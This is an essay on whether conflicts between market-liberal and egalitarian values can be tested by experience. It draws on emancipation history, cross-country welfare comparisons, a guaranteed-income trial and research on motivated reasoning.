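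Britain abolished slavery in its colonies in 1834, but it made most former slaves in Jamaica "apprentices", who owed their old masters up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, explains that the government planned four to six years of this, depending on the job, to turn slaves into wage workers. Magistrates took over the planters' power to punish the apprentices, and the planters received £6 million for their loss of property. The apprentices saw that much of slavery remained and resisted, and the scheme ended in 1838, two years early. The question then was whether wages alone would keep people on the sugar estates.

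Many abolitionists had expected freed people to stay on the plantations. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) points out that when British abolitionists hoped freed people would become "peasants", they meant plantation labourers, not smallholders. Yet many freed people left to farm unsettled land for themselves. Encounter Books' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* reports that free labour was more expensive and less reliable for the West Indian estates than slavery had been, and that exports fell. Gabriel (2023), in *The Experiment and Its Challenges*, describes the colonies' economies faltering in the 1840s, while former slaves asserted their rights as workers and forced American abolitionists to see the limits of a strict belief in free labour.

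After slavery ended in the United States in 1865, the question was whether free people would grow cotton. Planters wanted them to work in gangs, under an overseer, on yearly contracts. Several Southern states passed laws, the Black Codes, that let officials arrest people without a job and hire them out. Freed people wanted their own land. Svabek argues that they believed they needed it to have privacy, rely on themselves and build communities. The federal government gave some families plots on the Atlantic coast and then returned most of the land to its former owners. Freed people kept refusing gang work, and sharecropping emerged as a compromise. Each family worked its own plot without an overseer and gave the landowner a share of the crop, often half. By 1880 the South was growing more cotton than before the war, but many sharecroppers were deep in debt to landowners and merchants.

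So the prediction about work was wrong. Freed people worked for themselves and their families, and in the American South they also grew cotton. According to Fuerstein, Anderson concludes from the British case that pay alone could make people productive enough. This conclusion fits the Jamaican estates less well than the cotton fields, because many freed people in Jamaica preferred their own land to the wages on offer. But that preference was not laziness, and it refutes the belief that freed people wanted only subsistence about as well as high sugar exports would have.

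The freed people also changed what others understood by freedom. Many white abolitionists had thought a worker was free if an employer paid him and did not own him. The freed people wanted to work without an overseer, to control their families' time and to have land that nobody could evict them from. Anderson finds that in all three countries they gained more freedom than the abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have given them. This is better evidence for experiments in living than the prediction about work. The abolitionists were right about slavery but misjudged what should replace it, and they found this out because the freed people refused to accept their version of freedom.

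Both A and B could welcome this history. A will notice that the freed people wanted to own private property and keep what they produced, and B will notice that they wanted land redistributed. A could hardly object to the redistribution, since Nozick's principle of rectification gives people who worked for generations without pay a strong claim to the estates they worked.

### Who grades the test?

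A Jamaican planter looking at sugar exports could say that emancipation had failed, while a family with its own garden and free evenings could say that it had succeeded. The main objection to experiments in living is that people with different values will always disagree about the results in this way. Anyone who judges an experiment needs a criterion for a good result, so the regress argument applies here too. If the criterion comes from the value system being tested, the test is circular, and supporters of rival systems can reject the result.

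Dewey's account seems especially open to this objection. He tells people to see whether they value the consequences, but they will judge those consequences by the values they already have. He also thought a solution succeeds if it solves the problem as the people concerned describe it, but A describes the problem as high taxes and B as poverty. Eames, who examines how mere valuing is supposed to turn into evaluation, calls Dewey's theory "vague and incomplete".

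People can also explain away a bad result. When Jamaican estates did badly, planters blamed the laziness of the freed people, and many abolitionists tended to blame the planters' behaviour. Either side could make its view self-validating in this way.

One remedy is for people to state their predictions beforehand. Slaveholders in the American South wrote at length that slaves were happier than the "wage slaves" of the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This counts against the slaveholders by their own standard, the slaves' happiness. In the same way, before a tax rise, B could predict that the wait for an operation will fall from a year to three months, and A could predict that one shop in five in his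 street will close. If the wait stays at a year, B can't then call the tax a success on the grounds that it brought people together. But if the wait falls and the shops close, both predictions are right, and A and B still have to weigh one result against the other.

The objection also assumes that people end an experiment with the criterion they started with, but often they don't. Anderson observes that people regret even careful, fully informed decisions. Suppose a lawyer values professional success above everything else, becomes a partner at 35 and finds her life empty. By her old criterion everything has gone well, so she cannot be applying it when she regrets her choice. Mill likewise discovered that he would not be happy even if all his reforms succeeded. People can therefore come to reject a value system that has succeeded by its own criterion.

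A lack of regret is harder to interpret. Robert Owen, a Welsh mill owner, ran the Scottish factory village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century and described it as an experiment in his social principles. He housed and educated his workers better than other owners did, sent children to school before they went to work, and made a great deal of money. But Schliesser notes that the villagers learned Owen's principles from a very early age, and suggests that this amounted to indoctrination. Owen set out to make the villagers content, so their contentment is weak evidence that his principles were good.

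Some people live with a practice for years and learn nothing from it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* discusses John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to regard it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade, although he had seen more of its consequences than most of them had.

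Cases like his help to explain why Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, looks at how a change of norms came about as well as at its result. She asks how we can tell that a change is progress without assuming that the answer we prefer is right. She argues that we have reason to think it is progress if people reached the new norms by a process of learning, which includes reducing bias as well as experimenting. She compares this with medicine, where doctors trust a drug trial more if neither they nor the patients know who is taking the real drug. Doctors can recognise that this method is better before they know the result. In morality, the corresponding bias comes from power, because people who benefit from a rule and can impose it on others easily persuade themselves that it is fair. To correct this bias, the people on whom the rule is imposed must be able to protest and to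 cause enough disruption that the powerful cannot ignore them.

Anderson's example of bias is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery in 1781. He accepted that it violated the slaves' rights, but he proposed to free them so gradually that most of those born into slavery in his day would have remained slaves for decades. Yet he argued that women, whose rights were also being violated, should have equal rights at once. Anderson infers that he was biased about the slaves. We can see this without a rival moral theory, because he applied his own principle unequally. He could have replied that sudden emancipation would ruin the economy, as he believed, while votes for women would not. But that was a prediction, and he never put it to the slaves who would have to wait for their freedom.

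Fuerstein adds that agreement often follows a change instead of preceding it. When the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, opposition was massive and took many years to diminish. In his view, living under new institutions puts people into new relationships, which change how they feel about one another's concerns. Because people also get used to bad institutions, Fuerstein counts such changes as democratic experiments only if citizens are free to object and have a fair share of political power. By that standard, when Southern states stopped black people from voting, this did not show that equal citizenship had failed, because the states used violence and excluded the people they were harming.

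A critic will object that Anderson's method is still circular, because reducing bias and hearing everyone affected are themselves values, which a convinced believer in hierarchy need not accept. Considerations of evidence alone answer part of this objection. If a slaveholder claims that his slaves are content, they are the best witnesses, whatever anyone thinks of equality. But Anderson also holds that moral principles are those that people can will together, so mass resistance to a rule is itself strong evidence that the rule is wrong. A may not accept this about taxes. He could hear all his neighbours out, grant that none of them is biased, and still deny that their need gives them any say over what he earned. Her method would expose much self-serving argument on both sides, but it relies on a view about who has a say, which is part of what A and B disagree about.

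### Going to look together

Fogelin thought that argument becomes impossible once people have too little common ground, but such people can sometimes test their views by experience. One proposal is that they should restate a deep dispute until it depends on something they could experience together. They need not share a principle that explains why the experience matters, as long as each accepts, for his own reasons, that it would be relevant to the dispute. Argument is still useful because it helps them find such an experience.

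Suppose A calls a tax unfair and B defends it. When pressed, A says that the tax stops a hard-working shopkeeper from ever owning a house, and B says that without it, families in the next street will go without heating. They could check these claims by going through the shopkeeper's accounts with him over a year and visiting the families in January. B may find that the shopkeeper has no money left at the end of any month, and A may find children doing their homework in bed to keep warm. Either could be moved by what he sees without adopting the other's theory of justice.

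People can also agree and still be wrong. The French politician Édouard Herriot visited Ukraine in 1933, during a famine that killed millions, and said afterward that he had seen a flourishing country. His Soviet hosts had chosen what to show him. A and B should therefore decide for themselves which streets to visit, and talk to people who have no reason to please either of them.

Some of the dispute may remain however it is restated. A may still regard help for the cold families as charity and B as justice, with nothing further for them to observe. But they have learned how much of their original quarrel, possibly most of it, depended on things that one of them had not seen.

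### Values that nobody can try out

Living by some values is not supposed to produce any particular experience. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people floating in a tank any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Kraut (2024) notes that philosophers generally take the example to show that experience is only a minor part of well-being, although he thinks Plato and Aristotle could easily have accepted that well-being consists of experience.

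The example matters here because anyone inside the machine would report that all was well. A's belief in property is similar in that he thinks a thief who secretly took ten dollars from his account would wrong him even if he never noticed. An experiment can show how people fare where property is insecure, but it can't show whether an unnoticed theft, or a tax, wrongs the owner.

Other experiments cannot be undone. If a higher tax rate disappoints B, the government can lower it again, although the shops that closed may not reopen. A community that gives up its language, or a country that sells all its common land, cannot reverse the decision. People who grow up afterwards may be content, but they cannot easily compare the two ways of life because they know only one. When an experiment kills people, those it harmed most cannot judge it. These are reasons to try a new principle in one town before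 a whole country, and to keep the old arrangement going somewhere else.

A single experiment is hard to interpret, even if it can be reversed. Jamaica's sugar industry declined partly because its workers were free, but also because Britain began in 1846 to remove the duties that had protected West Indian sugar from foreign competitors, some of whom still used slaves. Haiti's poverty also had other causes, including the 150 million francs that France demanded in 1825 to compensate the former colonists. Owen claimed his principles were "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances", but the cooperative community he founded at New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825 broke up within about two years.

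Slavery is also an unusually clear case. The people who suffered under it had almost no say in it, and they showed their opposition whenever they could, sometimes by risking their lives to escape. A and B both have a vote, and neither would risk his life to escape a 40 per cent tax rate. To learn much about tax rates, they would need to compare many societies that tax and spend differently, and to study trials that give money to some families and not to others.

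## Can market-liberal and egalitarian societies be compared on both sides' criteria?

A and B could compare two societies by combining their criteria in one list. A might contribute economic growth, and B the condition of the poor. If one society does at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, it dominates the other. A and B can then agree that it is better without agreeing which criterion matters most.

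Suppose A and B each give every criterion a positive weight, multiply each society's scores by these weights and add up the results. The dominating society leads or ties on every criterion, and a positive weight cannot turn a lead into a deficit, so its total is higher whatever weights they choose.

If neither society dominates, the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose low-tax Freeport scores 7 for growth and 4 for the condition of its poor, while high-tax Fairhaven scores 5 and 8. If growth has weight *w* and the condition of the poor has weight 1 − *w*, Freeport comes first only if

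7*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*).

This simplifies to 6*w* > 4, so Freeport scores higher only if growth gets more than two thirds of the weight. If A gives growth 70 per cent, he prefers Freeport by 6.1 to 5.9. If he gives it 60 per cent and B gives it 30, they both prefer Fairhaven, though they disagree about how much growth matters.

The two-thirds figure depends on the scales A and B use. If B marks the condition of the poor out of 20 instead of 10, the scores of 4 and 8 become 8 and 16, and growth then needs more than four fifths of the weight. Dominance does not depend on the scale, because A and B only need to know which society is ahead on each criterion. They can therefore use dominance even if liberty and equality have no common unit.

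The result depends on which criteria the two sides list. If A lists low taxation as a criterion for its own sake, Fairhaven can never dominate Freeport, however well its people live. Each added criterion is one more on which the leading society could do worse.

### Three welfare states over ten years

Goodin, Headey and colleagues (1999) compared three real countries in this way in *The Real Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*. They started from the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen's classification of welfare regimes. Liberal regimes (represented by the United States) leave most of people's welfare to the market and rely more than the others on benefits for people who can show they are poor. Corporatist regimes (Germany) try to keep household incomes and social ties stable. Social democratic regimes (the Netherlands) redistribute income to make people more equal.

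The evidence came from panel studies, which interview the same people year after year. Most surveys question different people each time, so they can show that a tenth of the population was poor in two successive years but not whether it was the same tenth. In 1962 Milton Friedman illustrated why this matters by imagining two societies with the same spread of incomes in any one year. In one, families keep changing places in the income ranking, and in the other each family stays where it is. Friedman considered the second society more unequal, and he thought competitive capitalism tends to produce the first kind, a claim that panel studies can test.

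Goodin and colleagues used ten years of data from each country, ending in 1992 for the United States and 1994 for the other two. They judged all three regimes by efficiency, poverty, equality, social integration, stability and autonomy. They then judged each regime by its own aims, which Headey and his co-authors (2000) set out in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Economic Efficiency and a Generous Welfare State?* The liberal regime prioritises growth, tries not to discourage work and reserves help for those in greatest need. The corporatist regime prioritises stable household incomes and social integration, and the social democratic regime prioritises minimising poverty, inequality and unemployment.

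Over the decade, output per head rose by 17 per cent in both the United States and Germany and by 19 per cent in the Netherlands, so redistribution did not visibly slow the Dutch economy. Goodin and colleagues concluded that the social democratic regime equalled or beat the other two on every criterion, making it the best choice whatever a person's priorities.

Two members of the team, Headey and Muffels, published detailed results from the same panels for 1987–96 in *Policy Goals and Outcomes in 'Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism'* (2003). They studied households headed by someone aged 25 to 59 and divided each household's income by the square root of its size, assuming that four people living together need about twice as much as one person living alone. Except for output per head, the figures below are for these households, with incomes measured after taxes and benefits.

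| 1987–96 | United States | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per head | 14.4% | 16.4% | 20.6% |
| Median rise in income | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| People whose income rose | 66.0% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| Median gain of the poorest fifth, relative to national median income | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Median climb of the poorest fifth, in percentile places | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| Inequality of ten-year incomes (Theil index; 0 = complete equality) | 0.222 | 0.083 | 0.061 |
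| People whose income fell by more than 10% in three or more years | 54.3% | 36.2% | 37.3% |

If Americans had moved up and down the income scale often enough, their incomes would have been much more equal over ten years than in a single year. Adding up incomes over ten years reduced measured inequality by 23 per cent in the United States, but by 36 per cent in the Netherlands, where inequality was already far lower. By the measure Friedman recommended, the most redistributive of the three countries was therefore also the most equal. This does not refute his claim that capitalism allows more movement than other systems, because all three countries are capitalist.

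### Was it a fair comparison?

Headey and Muffels rank the Netherlands "first or equal first on all goals", but the United States leads in two rows of their table. The typical American's income rose by about six percentage points more than the typical Dutch person's, and the poorest fifth of Americans gained more relative to the national median. Headey and Muffels treat the three countries as roughly equal in living standards because output per head grew fastest in the Netherlands and slightly more Dutch people ended the decade better off. That judgment is reasonable, but it required weighing one measure against another, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary. The paper from 2000 makes the more cautious claim that the Netherlands equalled the other two countries on "most" of the goals those countries prioritised.

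Headey, Goodin and colleagues had also found a weakness in the Dutch record. *Welfare Over Time* (2008; first published in 1997) reported that very few Dutch people were poor when incomes were averaged over five years, but that fewer people seemed to escape poverty by working than in the United States. The team took this as evidence of "efficiency losses". A thinks that people should support themselves where they can, so he would count this against the Netherlands even if nobody there went hungry.

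Critics also doubted that one country could represent a whole type. The review article *Who's Who in the 'Real World'* (2001) called the book impressive but questioned what the three countries stand for. The Dutch welfare state had corporatist origins, and it lacked Sweden's high public employment and strong commitment to helping people find jobs. Goodin and colleagues concede in the chapter *National embodiments* (1999) that the available data forced them to use the Netherlands, because Sweden's panel survey had interviewed people too irregularly to be useful. They defend the choice by arguing that Dutch taxes and benefits were social democratic even if Dutch labour policy was not.

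Their other defence is that the Netherlands was the most successful economy of its type, and that the best cases show what a society can achieve. But choosing the Netherlands made a large difference to the result. Between 1985 and 1994, output per head grew by 1.9 per cent a year in the Netherlands, 1.3 per cent in Denmark and not at all in Sweden. With Sweden as the example, social democracy would have lost on growth. The Dutch case shows that a country can combine equality with growth, but A cannot infer from it how likely his own country would be to succeed if it copied Dutch policies.

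The choice of decade also affected the comparison. All three countries had a recession in the middle of the decade, but the American one was the worst and the Dutch one was very mild. Since the financial crisis of 2008, output per head has grown faster in the United States than in the Netherlands.

Even a fair comparison of results leaves their causes uncertain. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a market-liberal think tank in London, published a book by Nima Sanandaji which, as the IEA (2016) presents it, argues that the Nordic countries had good social outcomes and low inequality before they had large welfare states. If so, B credits the welfare state with results that predate it. The American sociologist Kenworthy, in *The Good Society*, compares the Nordic countries to subjects in a trial of social democratic policies and finds the results very encouraging. But nobody assigned those policies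 to countries at random, so the Nordic countries may differ from the others in ways that would have helped them even without the policies.

The evidence that large welfare states do little harm to growth is broader. Lindert (2006), in *What Has Happened to the Inefficient Welfare State*, found that larger tax-financed transfers had no negative effect on national output in the rich countries since 1980. He attributes this to how governments designed their taxes and benefits, so his finding does not show that every large welfare state is harmless. Still, a market liberal who predicts that high social spending must make a country poor has to explain why it so often has not done so.

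A's most serious objection is that the six criteria are values people have traditionally expected welfare states to serve. They include efficiency but not A's freedom to keep what he earns. However, adding a criterion for freedom would not necessarily favour A. According to the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Denmark, Sweden and Norway rank highest for personal freedom on an index from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington. That index covers matters such as speech, assembly and relationships. Economic freedom is measured separately, and high taxes lower a country's score. A can therefore accept that Danes have a great deal of personal freedom and still object that high taxes limit their economic freedom.

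None of the three countries was close to A's ideal society, either. Even the smallest of their governments took about 30 per cent of national output in taxes. In *Conclusions* (1999), the book's final chapter, Goodin and colleagues write that any of the three regimes is better than "the uncorrected market" at reducing poverty, increasing equality and promoting integration, stability and autonomy. But researchers usually estimate the market's results by removing the effects of taxes and benefits from people's actual incomes. People who expect a state pension save less for old age than they would without one, so their market income in retirement does not show how they would have lived in a society without state pensions.

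### Seventeen countries

Members of the team returned to the question in *Western Welfare Capitalisms in Good Times and Bad* (2023), using data on 17 countries from 2005 to 2019 and on governments' responses to Covid over the next two years. It sorts the countries into Anglo-American, Scandinavian, Southern European and Western European groups and compares them on poverty, income and wealth, gender inequality, autonomy, growth, security and life satisfaction. It concludes that the Scandinavian regimes do "as well or better than other regimes in all policy domains".

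This is a claim of dominance, and the evidence for it is better than the earlier book's. The case for social democracy no longer depends on the doubtful example of the Netherlands, and the period includes a severe financial crisis. But the result compares groups of countries across broad areas of policy. One group can do better than another even if some of its members don't, and a tie in an area such as growth can hide one side's lead on a particular measure. Wealth is the most likely weak point. The book's chapter on it is titled "Wealth inequality: the one that got away", and by some estimates Swedes own wealth about as unequally as Americans do. Scandinavia could therefore tie with the other groups on wealth only because they all do badly, which would preserve the dominance but give B little reason to be pleased.

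The result also depends on measuring growth rather than the level of output. The IEA (2025) notes that even people who admired the Nordic model used to accept that Americans produced more per head than Swedes or Danes. They thought much better social outcomes were worth the difference. They may have been right, but that depends on how much weight each criterion gets. If A puts output per head on the list, the United States leads Sweden and Denmark on at least one criterion. So dominance holds on the book's own list, but not on every list a market-liberal could reasonably write.

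The evidence still narrows the dispute. If Scandinavian countries match their rivals on growth and do better on poverty and security, A must weight the remaining criteria, such as output per head or low taxes, very heavily to rank a market-liberal country first. He may be willing to, but he can no longer argue that equality leaves everybody much worse off.

### One trial, two verdicts

A randomised trial can settle a question about causes that a comparison of countries leaves open. In the United States, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The amounts were assigned at random. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

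In the September 2025 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, excluding the payments, and worked one or two hours a week less. Their labour market participation rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, a difference that OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, had first put at 2.0 points. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents, leaving it about 71 cents better off.

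Neither side's predictions were entirely right. Recipients' hours and earnings fell by only 5 or 6 per cent, so anyone who expected them to give up work in large numbers was wrong. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although supporters of a guaranteed income had hoped that people would use the security to find better ones. Of the ways recipients spent their time, leisure increased most, and the researchers could rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Parents spent more on their children, about 13 per cent more according to City Journal, an American magazine sceptical of such schemes.

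Some of this might change in a permanent programme, but whether it would is also a question of fact. A person who knows the payments will end after three years has a reason to keep his job, and a government would have to raise taxes to pay everyone, whereas these payments came from private donors.

The extra leisure is different because A and B can agree on how much there was and still disagree about whether it was good. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American market-liberal group, treated it as a bad result. Its account of the trial, *A Second Working Paper Shows That People Who Receive a Guaranteed Income* (2024), describes the findings as disappointing for supporters because many recipients worked less and did not use the free time productively. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that policymakers should also consider that recipients showed through their choices how much they value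 time away from work. B could welcome the free time for that reason, and could also point out that rich people who take time off do not usually have to show that they used it well.

Market-liberals normally regard people's free choices as good evidence of what benefits them, which puts A in an awkward position. If a shop assistant prefers two hours at home to two hours' wages, A has no obvious ground for saying that she is worse off. He can reply that she made the choice with somebody else's money. In this trial the money came from willing donors and a research grant, but a permanent programme would take it from taxpayers, who might also like to work less. His best objection is therefore about who pays, which the number of hours she worked cannot settle.

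The trial also shows a limit of pooling criteria. If A counts every hour off work as a loss and B counts it as a gain, neither programme can dominate the other when people work different hours under each. A and B could avoid this by scoring recipients' welfare and the cost to taxpayers separately. They would then agree that the payments improved welfare, at least for a year, and increased the cost, but they would still have to weigh one against the other.

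### Predictions about what markets do

Many moral arguments about markets also contain predictions. In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), the economist Albert Hirschman traced several predictions of what would go right or wrong under capitalism, without judging capitalism itself. He found four main theories about how markets change a society.

| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
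| **The market is dominant** | Trade makes people honest, reliable and gentle. | Self-interest wears away the honesty and trust that trade needs. |
| **Older institutions survive** | A feudal past leaves a variety of groups and ideas that protects liberty. | Aristocratic values and institutions keep the market from developing properly. |

The idea that trade improves people was popular in the eighteenth century. In a manual for merchants, Samuel Ricard wrote that a trader learns to be honest and prudent because he needs to succeed, and avoids open vice for fear of damaging his credit. In 1976, by contrast, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that markets depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint inherited from earlier societies, and that the pursuit of individual advantage was using up this inheritance.

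Ricard and Hirsch both valued honesty, so their disagreement does not require anyone to choose between value systems. The same is true of A and B if A says markets teach people to keep their word and B says markets teach them to cheat. They could compare how often people repay debts or return lost wallets in places that rely on trade to different degrees.

Both may be right. Hirschman thought it very likely that markets build up trust and wear it down at the same time, just as a firm has both income and expenses. A shopkeeper learns to treat strangers fairly because he wants them to come back, and he may also begin to calculate what each friendship is worth to him. A and B would need to know which effect is larger, and under what conditions. Hirschman also suggested that each theory might be true of a particular country or period, since its proponents usually had one in mind. He complained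 that people had developed these theories for generations with hardly any contact between them, and suspected that thinkers resist combining them because it is more impressive to predict something inevitable.

The theory about surviving aristocratic institutions is the hardest to test. Every society still has some older institutions, so a market-liberal could blame them for any failure unless he names them in advance and says what should improve once they are gone.

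### What outcomes cannot test

Suppose two countries have the same scores on everything A and B have listed, but the founders of one bought their land and the founders of the other seized theirs. Nozick holds that justice depends on how people acquired their holdings, so by his principle the first country may be just and the second unjust. Historians can find out how each country's founders got their land, but no measurement of how people live now can show whether that history matters to justice.

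B also has convictions of this kind. Suppose one country supports its poor through taxes and another through gifts from a few very rich families, and the poor are equally well off and secure in both. B may still prefer the first, because he thinks people should receive what they need as a right, not as a favour. He could not find out whether he is correct by collecting more data on their incomes.

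If A treats his property rights as a limit on government rather than something to weigh against other goods, he can call a society unjust for taxing him even if it matches or beats every alternative on both sides' criteria. But then growth is not his own reason for wanting low taxes, and he should admit this when he tells B that low taxes help the poor.

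## Do evidence and discussion change what people value?

So far, A and B have been more patient and honest than most voters, who get tired, dislike losing an argument, and may trust a study of taxes only if they like its conclusion. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have measured how ordinary people respond to evidence and discussion, but their results bear only indirectly on whether reason can settle a conflict of values. An argument can be good even if A ignores it, and he may give in because everyone else in the room disagrees with him, even though nobody has shown that he was wrong.

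The results bear more directly on claims about what people can do. Fogelin thought argument becomes impossible when people have too little in common, and a few clear cases of such people convincing each other would be evidence against this. Failures would be weaker evidence for it, since people may also fail because they are in a hurry or have the facts wrong. The results also bear on methods such as reflective equilibrium, which asks people to revise conflicting judgments and is of little practical use if hardly anybody can do that.

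A person can change his mind about a fact, a policy or an ultimate value. Suppose A opposes an inheritance tax because he thinks it would take a third of his house from his children. He learns that it exempts everyone but the very rich, and decides to support it. He has changed a belief and a policy view, but he may value property as much as before. To find out whether his values had changed, a researcher would have to hold the facts fixed. She could perhaps describe an imaginary country in full and ask A whether it was just, once before he learned about the exemption and again some months later. Researchers seldom do this. They usually ask about policies, and readers have to infer which beliefs and values led to the answers.

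### Facts about inequality

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, ran online survey experiments with about 10,000 Americans. In the main experiment, half of the roughly 4,000 participants went straight to the questions. The others first entered their household income and saw how many Americans earned more than they did, and what they would have been earning if everyone's income had grown at the same rate since 1980. They also saw a chart showing that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates, and a slide explaining that only the largest 0.1 per cent of estates paid estate tax.

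| | Share agreeing without the information | Effect of the information (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% | +12.0 |
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74.0% | +5.0 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% | +3.3 |
| Trust the government | 15.8% | −2.9 |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% | +35.7 |

The information made people more worried about inequality but, except for the estate tax, did not make them much more supportive of policies to reduce it. It increased their concern by over a third of the gap between liberals and conservatives. But it raised the average tax rate they wanted for the richest 1 per cent by less than one percentage point, under a tenth of the liberal-conservative gap on that question. It had no significant effect on support for food stamps.

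Distrust of government explains part of this. In a further experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues asked some people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout before asking about policy. These questions lowered people's trust in the government and their support for programmes against poverty. In another experiment, people saw what the minimum wage and food stamps provide for a poor family, and their support for the minimum wage and most of the programmes rose. So someone can be appalled by inequality and still reasonably oppose a tax, if he expects politicians to waste the money. He may share B's values but disagree with B about how far to trust the government.

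Correcting a false belief accounts for only part of the rise in support for a higher estate tax. In one of the later surveys, only 12 per cent of those without the information could pick out the share of people whose estates pay the tax. The survey compared two short versions of the slide. One gave the bare facts in four sentences, and the other had a picture of a mansion and a remark that the tax can help to level the playing field. Slightly more people learned the right answer from the bare facts, but that version raised support for a higher tax by only 11 points, against 29 for the version with the mansion. More than half of the mansion version's effect therefore came from something other than the fact. Unlike the picture, the remark about the playing field is a moral reason, which people may have found convincing.

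A month after one round of the main experiment, 145 of its 1,039 participants answered the questions again. Among them, the effect on support for the estate tax had fallen from 34 points to 20. Kuziemko and colleagues call it "virtually unchanged", which understates the fall, though with so few people the fall could be due to chance.

### Reading data in line with one's values

Information can correct a belief only if people interpret it properly, and their values can affect how they interpret it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to form factual beliefs that fit their groups' values. In a 2011 study, he and two colleagues described a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and asked Americans whether he was a trustworthy expert on climate change. When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, people with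 individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to accept him as an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were less likely to accept him. Both sides could therefore sincerely say that most experts agreed with them.

In a 2017 paper on "motivated numeracy", Kahan and three colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers resist this. Some of the 1,111 American participants saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

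| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better. 75 per cent of them did (223 out of 298), compared with 84 per cent of those who did not use it (107 out of 128). This is easy to miss because the largest group was the 223 people who used the cream and got better, but people who were good with numbers were more likely to see it. Other participants saw the same figures under headings that compared crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that had not. The researchers swapped the headings for half of this group, so that the figures favoured the ban for some people and counted against it for others. Here, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The most numerate people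 were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited them, compared with about 25 points for the least numerate.

Later researchers have confirmed the bias but not the claim that numeracy makes it worse. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a preregistered analysis and did not find clear support for that claim. In Sweden, Therese Lind and colleagues gave about 1,000 adults similar tables about refugees and crime. People who thought of themselves as nationally minded did about 18 points better than the globally minded when the figures linked refugees to more crime, and about 20 points worse when the figures linked them to less. In this study, the more numerate people were less biased. Corrections also don't usually make people believe a false claim more firmly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues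 with more than 10,000 Americans, and reported in 2019 that none had this effect.

These experiments show values influencing people's factual beliefs, but they didn't change the values themselves. They suggest that A and B would have trouble leaving their principles aside to settle the facts first. The skin cream result suggests a remedy, though, since the same people could read the same table well enough when they had no stake in it. A and B could cover up the headings, agree on what the figures show, and only then find out which column is the high-tax country.

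### The theory of surprise

If people fit the evidence to their values, it is puzzling that anyone ever changes sides. The anthropologist Michael Thompson and the political scientists Richard Ellis and Aaron Wildavsky offered an explanation in *Cultural Theory* (1990). They described a few basic ways of life, each combining values with expectations about the world.

- Individualists expect the world to forgive mistakes and reward skill, so they want people to be free to experiment.
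- Egalitarians expect it to be fragile, so that a greedy few can ruin it for everybody.
- Hierarchists expect it to be safe within limits that experts can find and enforce.
- Fatalists expect a lottery.

People interpret experience through these expectations. A shopkeeper who believes that the market rewards effort will put a neighbour's bankruptcy down to laziness, and will hardly notice that it could be evidence against his belief. An event surprises a person only if he expected something else and cannot easily explain it away. Thompson, Ellis and Wildavsky held that one surprise rarely changes anybody, but that surprises add up until people move to a way of life that makes better sense of them. Which way of life they choose depends partly on the kind of surprise. An individualist who works hard for twenty years and has nothing to show for it may become a fatalist, while one who lives through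 a banking crash may decide that markets need firm supervision. An egalitarian may be surprised that risk-takers keep prospering and the disaster he predicted never comes.

This resembles MacIntyre's epistemological crisis, but MacIntyre wanted to know when a change of outlook is justified, and *Cultural Theory* explains only why it happens. An outlook can change for reasons that don't justify the change. If effort has gone unrewarded for twenty years, the shopkeeper has good reason to doubt that markets reward effort. But this doesn't give him good reason to abandon the principle that people own what they earn, since that principle doesn't imply that everyone will earn much. Someone who gives up both together may have no good reason for the change in values.

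The political scientist Yotam Margalit found evidence that partly fits the theory. In repeated surveys of the same Americans between 2007 and 2011, those who lost their jobs became more supportive of welfare spending. Republicans moved further than Democrats, as one would expect if they had been less prepared to need help. But much of the new support disappeared once people's circumstances improved, which looks more like a change of interests than of values.

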